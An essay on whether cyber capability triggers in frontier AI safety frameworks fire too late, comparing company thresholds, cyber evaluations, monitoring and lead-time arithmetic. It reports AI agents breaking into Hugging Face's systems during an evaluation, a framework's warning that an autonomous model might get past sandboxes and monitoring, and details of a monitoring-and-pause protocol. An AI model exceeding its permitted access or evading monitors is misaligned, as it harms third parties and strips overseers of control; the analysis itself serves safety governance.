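# Do end-to-end autonomy triggers for AI cyber hazard fire too late?

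## Cyber triggers and the two things they can measure

A frontier safety framework is a document that states in advance which abilities would make an AI model dangerous, how its developer will test for them, and what the developer will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it and a first company tried it. Sixteen companies voluntarily promised to produce such a document at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. California's Senate Bill 53 has since made this a legal duty for large developers, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers.

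Nine of the twelve frameworks contain what METR calls capability thresholds. Google DeepMind calls them "critical capability levels", and other writers prefer "tripwires". All of these are triggers, meaning capability levels, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or restrict a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's earlier definition, under which reaching the level means both that risk has risen under the existing safeguards and that the developer needs stronger ones. Similarly, Karnofsky (2024) writes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place, even if the developer has to delay release or further development.

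The company first writes down the capability, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Testers then measure each new model against that description, usually before release and often during training. If they conclude that the model has the capability, the company must put the promised protections in place. These might include training the model to refuse attack requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted customers, or better protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Nine of the twelve frameworks also commit the company to holding back a release if the protections are not ready.

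A filter that stops an intruder looking for a flaw also stops the engineer who wants to patch it, so a developer that kept its strictest protections on all the time would block a good deal of legitimate security work. Where the developer sets the trigger matters because it determines when those protections turn on.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compares capability with training compute and estimated risk as the basis for a trigger. Training compute is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly. Risk itself would be the right thing to measure, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Capability is a compromise between the two. The Forum's members have converged on two capabilities for cyber: giving substantial help to people with little expertise, and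 carrying out a whole attack with no human involved. Nearly all of them also treat the discovery of unknown software flaws as a marker. A cyber trigger can therefore measure either a single skill, such as finding those flaws, or the ability to carry out a complete attack.

### One intrusion, phase by phase

Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer keeps its customer records in an internal database, and a criminal wants a copy to hold for ransom. Security professionals describe such an operation as an attack chain, an ordered series of phases that must all succeed for the attack to reach its goal. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven phases. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to work out where in an attack AI makes a difference.

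The criminal begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the company's systems face the internet, what software runs on them and who works there. In weaponisation, the criminal prepares malicious code or a deceptive message to suit the target. Delivery gets it to the company, perhaps through an employee's inbox. In exploitation, a software flaw or somebody's mistake lets the criminal's code run on a company machine. Installation preserves that access after a restart, and command and control gives the criminal a channel for sending the code instructions.

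The next phase in the model is called "actions on objectives". In a corporate network it can be the longest phase, because the first machine compromised rarely holds the database. The criminal has to collect passwords, move from one machine to the next, gain wider permissions, find the records and copy them out, while trying to avoid detection by the company's security staff.

A component skill is one ability used in an intrusion, tested by itself. Examples include writing working attack code for a flaw in the manufacturer's mail server, moving between machines with stolen passwords, and composing the message that fools the employee. End-to-end autonomy is the ability to carry out the whole intrusion, from first look at the target to final goal, with no human help. The criminal would type one instruction and have the records some hours later. Plenty of models could do five phases well but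 need a person for the other two, so they would have many component skills but not end-to-end autonomy.

Part of the distance is arithmetic. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps. If a model managed each step 95% of the time, and any failure ended the attempt, it would finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95 to the power of 32). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. These figures are not predictions, because real agents can retry a failed step and success at one step is not independent of success at the next. But they show how a small gain in component skill can produce a large jump in completed attacks.

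### How testers measure each

The easiest test to run is a knowledge benchmark, a set of multiple-choice or open questions about security. It can show that a model correctly answers questions about moving between machines, but not that the model can carry out the move.

A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, comes closer. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or machine, and an AI agent (a model connected to tools such as a command line) must break in to reach it. Because each challenge isolates a task, CTF scores are the usual evidence about component skills. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges to reduce the chance that they had appeared in the model's training data. A Gemini model from early 2025 solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hard ones. Scores have risen a great deal since. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model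 could complete before April 2025, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later.

The Frontier Model Forum lists several defects of CTFs. The agent is given an explicit goal, while a real intruder faces much more ambiguity, and it may have already seen the solutions if the challenges are public. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing budget. Developers have no common standard for elicitation, so their scores are hard to compare.

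The nearest thing to a direct measurement of end-to-end autonomy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. UK AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", is much like the manufacturer's case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* says that the agent's goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database, that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, and that each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

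In the set-up that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes, evaluators record each milestone as the agent reaches it, so a run that stalls halfway still yields a partial score. The completion rate, a stricter measure, is the share of attempts in which the agent finishes every step. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole of its cyber range "The Last Ones". In UK AISI's results from May 2026, a later version of Mythos Preview finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* adds a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

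Those numbers are high for a task of that length, but the Forum warns that ranges often have no defenders. Several triggers count only attacks on a hardened target, meaning a system with current patches, active monitoring and competent defenders. Completing a range is weaker evidence that a model can attack such a target.

No human attacker takes part in any of these tests. Uplift is how much more a human attacker can do with the model than without it. Researchers measure it in controlled trials by giving some participants the model and others ordinary tools, then comparing their results. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one such trial, commissioned by UK AISI and run with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The uplift was statistically insignificant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges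 even with AI tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that null result, but its own findings largely supersede it. It compares AI agents with humans and concludes that the systems of April 2026 make offensive capability much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

Karnofsky cautions that easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. A model that can't do the easy task is far from being able to do the dangerous one, but passing doesn't clearly show that a model is dangerous. He proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For cyber, that would mean having operators as skilled as those of a moderately resourced state use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it.

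### Three meanings of "harm is possible"

Whether a trigger fires too late depends on when harm becomes possible, and people use that phrase for different events.

It can mean that a human attacker gains from the model. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. The agent did much of the technical work, but a human stayed heavily involved in directing it, so the attack harmed real victims without end-to-end autonomy as defined above.

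It can also mean that the model can attack alone. The worry is mostly about scale, because human operators need sleep and cost money, while an autonomous system could work on many targets at once.

It can also mean that the damage reaches the severe scale that frameworks address. California's legislators set that threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing over $100 billion. If all 17 victims of the extortion campaign had paid the highest demand, the payments would have totaled $8.5 million, not counting the cost of the disruption.

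Severe damage does not require autonomy, or even AI. The 2017 NotPetya malware caused an estimated $10 billion in losses. But a model that broke into a neglected small-business server by itself might do very little damage.

The order in which uplift and autonomy arrive is not fixed either. A tool will probably help skilled attackers who lack only one thing, such as a new exploit, before it can replace them. For novices, RAND's two results suggest that uplift and autonomy may arrive at about the same time. The models of 2025 gave novices little measurable help, and the wider access came with agents that do much of the work themselves.

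Lawmakers have not settled on whether cyber triggers should cover AI help to human attackers or only autonomous attacks. In the passages that METR reproduces, SB 53 covers expert-level assistance to a human for chemical or biological weapons, but its cyberattack clause covers only conduct with no meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar attack that a criminal directed throughout would seem to fall outside that clause. The European code, by contrast, includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors.

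### The objection and the reply

The objection to end-to-end triggers is that a model becomes useful to attackers one phase at a time, and a competent criminal can carry out whatever phases the model cannot. On this view, a trigger that requires the model to do everything alone fires after the useful help has begun, leaving the developer little or no lead time (the time between the trigger firing and the harm becoming possible) to put safeguards in place.

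That version combines several sources. Jackson and colleagues come closest to it. They classify the full compromise of a well-protected company, one of Meta's threat scenarios, as a low-probability, high-impact event, and warn that a focus on such events risks "overlooking more immediate, incremental risks". Their complaint is more about which risks developers focus on than about timing. Karnofsky proposes a tripwire at the level of top-tier intelligence services, then concedes that this is a high bar and that significant risks could emerge from narrower abilities.

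Supporters of end-to-end triggers reply that an attacker must complete every phase of an intrusion. Writing exploits is only one phase, and defenders also want models that can do it. A trigger based on that skill would fire for model after model while the risk of a severe attack barely increased, and staff who get an alarm every few months stop taking it seriously.

This view also combines points from several sources. Karnofsky again holds part of it, as he doubts that finding and exploiting flaws clearly poses a major risk by itself. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that a high score on a single CTF doesn't provide enough context to judge the effect on real attacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects to treating surface-level scores as complete measures of risk, and the Forum wants individual capabilities weighed together.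 The claim that skill triggers would fire constantly is an inference, mostly from how fast CTF scores have climbed.

Some of these sources have a stake in the answer. The Forum represents companies that would bear the burden of early triggers, Rodriguez and colleagues work at one of them, and Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their claims call for caution, though UK AISI, which sells no models, also says that CTFs test skills in isolation.

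The two sides are fairly close on method. Jackson and colleagues would break thresholds into elements and monitor those together rather than set an alarm on every skill, which is similar to the Forum's position. The remaining disagreement is largely factual and concerns the phases that the model cannot do. Rodriguez and colleagues call a phase a bottleneck if it presents the attacker with significant hurdles, and they argue that AI's main danger in cyber is that it could make such phases easy. If only the lack of a working exploit kept the criminal out of the manufacturer's network, a model with that one skill is enough, and a trigger set at full autonomy comes too late. The same model changes much less if the hard part was getting from the first machine to the database unnoticed, unless the criminal can hire somebody to do the rest.

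## What the published frameworks require before safeguards apply

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. High, the main trigger, covers both a model that supplies one missing exploit and a model that carries out a whole operation. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits how far attackers can scale up their operations. The framework names two ways to do this. The model can automate a whole operation against a target that is "reasonably hardened", or it can automate the work of finding "operationally relevant" flaws and exploiting them.

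High applies once a model can either find and exploit flaws or run a whole operation, so it fires earlier than a purely end-to-end trigger would. If a model learns to find and exploit flaws in March but can't run a whole operation until October, High applies from March. In the manufacturer's case, a model that could break into the mail server but couldn't find its way to the database might already qualify.

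Conditions inside an alternative have the opposite effect, since the model must meet all of them and the hardest one determines when it does. "Hardened" is one such condition. A model that can take over neglected networks by itself doesn't satisfy the whole-operation clause until it can also take over patched and monitored ones. "Without human intervention", which appears at Critical, is another. If a person has to help the model once per attack, the model doesn't meet the condition, no matter how many hours of work it saves the criminal.

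OpenAI's definition of High also leaves some room for judgment. "Including by" suggests that the two routes are examples, so a model might qualify by removing a bottleneck in another way. On a strict reading, though, automating exploits wouldn't be enough if exploits weren't the bottleneck. The definition also doesn't quantify "reasonably" or "operationally relevant".

Critical has the same structure but stricter conditions. A model can reach it by building working zero-day exploits, meaning attack code for flaws unknown to the software's makers, for flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It can also reach it by devising and carrying out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal. This second condition requires a new strategy as well as end-to-end autonomy, so a model that ran the entire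 intrusion at the manufacturer on its own, using familiar techniques, would not meet it.

The zero-day clause has already made a difference. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model Astra reached Critical, and the evidence it describes concerns exploits. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox (which isolates web code) and ran commands on the host computer. It combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On a test of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The paper describes no complete intrusion into a company's network, so OpenAI would have needed different evidence if Critical had contained only its end-to-end clause.

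OpenAI also described the level less strictly than its framework does. It wrote that Astra can do this work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow much more human help than the framework's "without human intervention".

### How the other companies define their triggers

The Frontier Model Forum published the cyber thresholds of six member companies side by side, as they stood in January 2026. Meta's are the easiest to sort because Meta lists outcomes separately, so any one of them is enough to meet the threshold. "Cyber 1" is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, such as one with full patching and multi-factor authentication. "Cyber 2" is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. "Cyber 3" covers fraud and scams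 on a scale that does widespread economic damage, and requires no intrusion.

Cyber 2 depends on the defenders as well as the model. If software companies use AI to patch faster, a model has to produce exploits faster to reach the same level. That seems reasonable as a measure of danger, but testers can't determine whether a model has reached Cyber 2 by examining the model alone.

The Forum's table lists one level for Google DeepMind, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The definition doesn't mention autonomy, hardened targets or any particular skill, so a model that supplied only an exploit could qualify if a lack of exploits was what held attackers back. But someone has to estimate the expected harm, which capability triggers were meant to avoid.

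Google's first framework, from 2024, had an autonomy level, since dropped, alongside its uplift level. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. That required end-to-end autonomy but not a hardened target, so the level could have fired well before Meta's Cyber 1.

Amazon's trigger concerns a component skill used by a person. A model must materially help a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security, discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Help with discovery alone isn't enough. Amazon also counts only help beyond what public research and tools already provide, so a new model that is no more capable than a freely downloadable one adds nothing by this measure. By contrast, when OpenAI decides which risks to track, it uses a fixed baseline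 of what people could do with the tools of 2021.

Microsoft's framework has four levels, and none requires full autonomy. At Medium, the model partly automates tasks for a low-skilled attacker, such as phishing and choosing targets, but not the execution of an attack. At High, it meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. At Critical, it either meaningfully helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws or enables a well-funded expert to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. Including experts is unusual. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks generally leave out highly skilled groups, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm.

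Anthropic's entry is the broadest, covering the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, with zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and hard-to-detect network intrusions as examples. But in the Responsible Scaling Policy in force at that date, this was a capability to investigate, with no required level of safeguards. Anthropic's cyber tiers are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's law.

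| Trigger | Could exploit skills alone be enough? | Could a human attacker do part of the work? | Must the target be well defended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Yes | Possibly; the wording is "automating" | Only in the whole-operation clause |
| OpenAI Critical | Yes, for zero-day exploits | No | Yes |
| Meta Cyber 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Meta Cyber 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google uplift level 1 | Yes, if it adds enough expected harm | Yes | No |
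| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft High | Yes, if it enables highly disruptive attacks | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Critical | Yes | Yes | Only in the expert clause |
| Anthropic cyber operations | Yes | Yes | No |

Among the six companies' triggers, only Meta's Cyber 1 is purely end-to-end, and Meta also has Cyber 2. So none of the companies waits for end-to-end autonomy alone before applying safeguards. The objection that such triggers fire too late applies more directly to SB 53's cyberattack clause, which covers only autonomous attacks.

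The Frontier Model Forum's table only loosely supports its February 2026 finding that members' thresholds converge on non-expert uplift and autonomous attack. Amazon, Google and Microsoft define their levels by uplift, and none of the three requires an autonomous attack. OpenAI and Meta define theirs mostly by automation and don't mention non-experts. Anthropic's wording, "enhance or automate", comes closest to covering both. The Forum says its table shows only thresholds on which there is consensus, so the full frameworks may differ more.

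Companies may use the same words to mean different things. They describe the uplift they worry about as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum notes that developers must still judge how much that is. They also have not agreed on what counts as best practice for a well-protected target. The Forum leaves open whether uplift should mean a large advantage for one attacker or a small one for many novices. Two companies could therefore agree on all of a model's test scores and still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

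### What firing obliges a company to do

At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. It must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that no user asked for, before it deploys the model internally on a large scale. While the model is still in development, High requires only security controls.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The High threshold also imposes some requirements during development, but the full duty to protect against what the model might do in training or testing begins only at Critical.

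In describing the risks at High, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a model with "long-range autonomy" as well as cyber skill might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Long-range autonomy here means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It was previously part of a category that OpenAI tracked formally, but the 2025 version of the framework made it a research category with no threshold of its own. That version still requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked category.

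In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it thought riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. The intrusion happened during testing, which the written duties at High only partly covered. Even a trigger that fires in time can leave a gap if its safeguards apply to the wrong stage of a model's life.

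At the other companies, the duty mostly arises at release. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all require safeguards before deploying a model with a high rating. Meta's 2025 framework also covered development. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of the framework's outcomes if it couldn't reduce the risk, and would not release one that gave significant help towards an outcome without fully enabling it. Because of this lower tier, Meta would have to act earlier than the wording of Cyber 1 suggests.

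### Changes after the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places that model at High. In practice, a safeguard that the framework reserves for Critical now applies to some models at High. The requirement depends on a comparison with an existing model, which is easier to apply than a test that depends on what "hardened" means.

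According to OpenAI, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That is a lot to use on every model, which helps explain why a developer would want a trigger for starting the monitoring.

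OpenAI went further with Astra once it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypted saved versions of the model and required the model to pass an alignment test before internal use.

It is less clear whether this amounted to the halt the framework prescribes. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, then continued smaller runs under tighter controls. It restarted its large frontier run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The framework allows development to resume once the company has specified a Critical standard. In these posts, OpenAI listed new requirements for Astra and its training environment, but it didn't set out a general Critical standard.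 OpenAI also decides whether it has complied. Its internal safety group makes recommendations, its leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

Later proposals would make development safeguards depend less on any cyber level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called the requirement an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices.

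OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, with separate sets for research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports from that post that frontier training environments no longer connect to the live internet and that staff can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures protect against a model whose dangerous skills nobody has measured yet, which no capability trigger can do.

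OpenAI kept its existing cyber levels while it made these changes. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company rated a new security model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, explains the rating by citing the zero-day clause, worded much as OpenAI wrote it in 2025.

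At the end of that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This trigger would be based on general capability, so companies would still need another way to decide when hacking ability is dangerous.

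### One wording for two sizes of harm

OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and it defines three cyber tiers. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known attack methods. Tier 2 repeats the two alternative criteria for High in the Preparedness Framework and adds that the model must give substantial uplift to small organisations. Tier 3 has the same definition as Critical. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further protections.

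The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents at California's much lower threshold of $1 billion. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many harms below the higher figure, and it could apply a wider margin of caution under the Frontier Governance Framework. But the two documents use nearly the same capability levels to warn of losses that differ by a factor of hundreds. A $1 billion attack presumably takes less skill than a $200 billion one, so a level that fires a few months before the larger attack becomes possible may fire after the smaller one already is.

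## How much lead time a trigger needs

A trigger's lead time runs from the day a model reaches the trigger to the day a model can do the harm it guards against. It has to cover the full interval between a company's tests, because a model may reach the trigger the day after one test and the company may not find out until the next. It also has to cover the time staff need to judge the results and, if no safeguards are ready, to build and test them.

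Building safeguards probably takes the longest. Karnofsky argues that a tripwire makes sense only for protections that are costly or need a lot of preparation, because a company could adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as a risk looked plausible. His examples include securing a model's weights against thieves who may have inside help, and getting a model to refuse harmful requests reliably without refusing nearly everything. In 2024 he called reliable refusal an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date.

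### Turning a gap in capability into months

One common measure of capability is task length, the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. Suppose that this length doubles every d months. Then a trigger set at length T comes before a harmful length H by

d × log₂(H/T) months.

The logarithm counts the doublings between T and H, and each doubling takes d months. If the trigger is set at the harmful length (T = H), the logarithm is zero and there is no lead time, however slow progress is. This is the simplest form of the objection to end-to-end triggers. Halving T adds d months of lead time, whether T falls from 20 hours to 10 or from 2 hours to 1.

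Suppose the company tests every three months, takes one month to judge the results and needs six months to build and test safeguards, for a total of 10 months. These figures are invented, as is its trigger, which it sets at a quarter of the harmful task length, or two doublings below it. If task length doubles every 8 months, the company has 16 months and finishes six months early. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the company has 9.4 months and finishes about 18 days too late.

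Both doubling times are estimates from UK AISI. The eight-month figure appeared in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured by experts' estimates of how long a person would take. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI described eight months as an estimated upper bound, so a company that planned around it was assuming the slowest growth consistent with AISI's estimate.

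The 4.7-month figure is an internal estimate from February 2026, which UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* made public that May. It covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. The testers required an 80% success rate and allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. They had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

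The stricter success rate doesn't explain the faster doubling, because the institute's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. The later starting date may explain some of the difference, since a curve fitted back to 2023 includes slower years. The estimate is also based on few models, and leaving out any one of them moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the illustration, that range runs from finishing almost two months late to finishing exactly on time.

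| Doubling time | Lead time from a trigger at a quarter of H | Margin if the company needs 10 months | Highest trigger that would leave 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | +6 months | 42% of H |
| 5.0 months | 10 months | 0 | 25% of H |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | −0.6 months | 23% of H |
| 4.1 months | 8.2 months | −1.8 months | 18% of H |

Even the bottom row may be too slow for the models of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above the trends the institute had fitted. Its suite contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once the testers lifted the token cap. With the cap lifted, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a task length. In May it could not tell whether the two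 models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### When progress comes in jumps

The formula assumes capability grows smoothly, but companies produce models one at a time, and a new model can exceed both T and H between tests. The trigger then gives the company no lead time, however long the average doubling time is.

Something similar happened on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI built to be harder than "The Last Ones", with stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. A company using this range as its trigger would have seen the success rate go from zero for one model to 100% for the next.

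The result should be discounted somewhat. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and that no human defenders were watching. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages, though, so they don't explain the jump.

UK AISI had not expected it either. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, adds that the institute had raised its forecasts throughout the year and progress still exceeded them. A developer that chooses T by extrapolating past results would probably underestimate progress too, and would find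 out only when the lead time turned out too short.

The 10 months in the illustration also leave out the time needed to build a new test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Running a test takes hours or days. But once models complete every task in the existing tests, the scores no longer show how far a new model is from H, and the company can't judge the results until someone builds a harder test. If that work starts only when the old test stops being useful, the illustrative company needs 15 months rather than 10. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, its trigger would have to be set at about 11% of the harmful length.

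A measure of partial progress could give earlier notice than a pass or fail. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, described work at Google DeepMind on how much help a model needs to finish a task it can't yet do alone. The team split tasks into smaller ones, had a person choose the best of several suggestions from the model, and measured the probability the model assigned to each step of a human solution. Together these give a number of "bits" of assistance, which the team hoped to plot over time to predict when it would reach zero. Phuong said there was very little work on estimating when models that fail an evaluation will start to pass it. The company's evaluations were supposed to trigger some time before a capability became critical, and Google has since tried to leave a safety buffer between its alarms and the dangerous level.

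### Blocking a release instead of giving warning

A good objection to this arithmetic is that a company has to be ready when it lets outsiders use the model, not when a dangerous capability first exists. If the trigger blocks release until the safeguards work, a shortage of lead time delays the release but doesn't harm the public. The company in the illustration would hold its model back for 18 days. Even with a trigger at the full harmful length, it could test the model before release, find that the trigger had fired, and wait seven months while it judged the results and built the safeguards.

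On this view, a trigger for blocking release needs to be accurate only on the day of the release decision, and it matters little whether the same test could have forecast the danger. A trigger for advance warning has to fire while the dangerous model is still some way off, so it will fire on models that are not yet dangerous. Much of the complaint that end-to-end triggers fire late is about poor warning, and these triggers could still be good at blocking releases.

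A company that hosts its own model also keeps some control after release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. That was clumsy, but it shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its users at short notice.

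UK AISI makes a related point about its own results. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying that important barriers lie between what a model does in a controlled test and what a real attacker can do with it. Developers monitor their models and add safeguards, and an attacker must also gain initial access and avoid or outrun the defenders. The institute's testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that customers encounter.

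The reply depends on the company testing the version it releases. After UK AISI first tested Mythos Preview, it received a later checkpoint (a version saved further on in training), which completed a range that no model had finished before. A company that tested only the earlier checkpoint would have cleared a weaker model than the one it released.

The company also has to be willing to wait. If the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow almost threefold during a seven-month hold. That gives the company a strong reason to decide that its test results were ambiguous. An earlier trigger shortens the delay, which makes the commitment easier to keep.

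### Harm that does not wait for release

When a company runs a model itself, the relevant date is when the model first gets access to tools, which may be during training. A test of the finished model comes too late, and it is also risky because it gives a possibly dangerous model tools and a target. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute that failure to human decisions about safeguards and isolation. They argue that regulators focus so much on the terms of public release that they neglect how companies deploy and contain models.

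Their diagnosis makes the trigger's timing less important in one respect, because a company that isolates every model properly doesn't need to know which one has crossed a threshold. But strict isolation and monitoring are expensive, and a company that reserves them for its most dangerous models has to decide which models those are before the first run. It can't use the new model's score, so it has to rely on the previous model's score and a forecast. A release-blocking trigger doesn't provide that advance warning.

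Security against theft has a similar deadline, because it has to be in place when the weights first exist. Postponing the launch doesn't stop a thief from using stolen weights, and the thief's copy runs without the company's filters, monitoring or account bans. Refusal training doesn't help much either, since anyone who holds the weights can often undo it easily. Karnofsky thought that strong protection for weights could take a great deal of planning and capacity-building. If so, a trigger that fires on the finished model leaves no time for it.

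Better tools can also make a model more dangerous after its release, without any change to its weights. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* looks at scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and break up a task. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with the best model in a minimal set-up. Historically, even the strongest new model in a simple scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has narrowed recently, and SWE-bench doesn't test hacking. Still, a developer that tests with a simple scaffold may underestimate what its customers can already do with the model. Phuong reported that a few weeks of work to raise Gemini's scores added another 30% or so.

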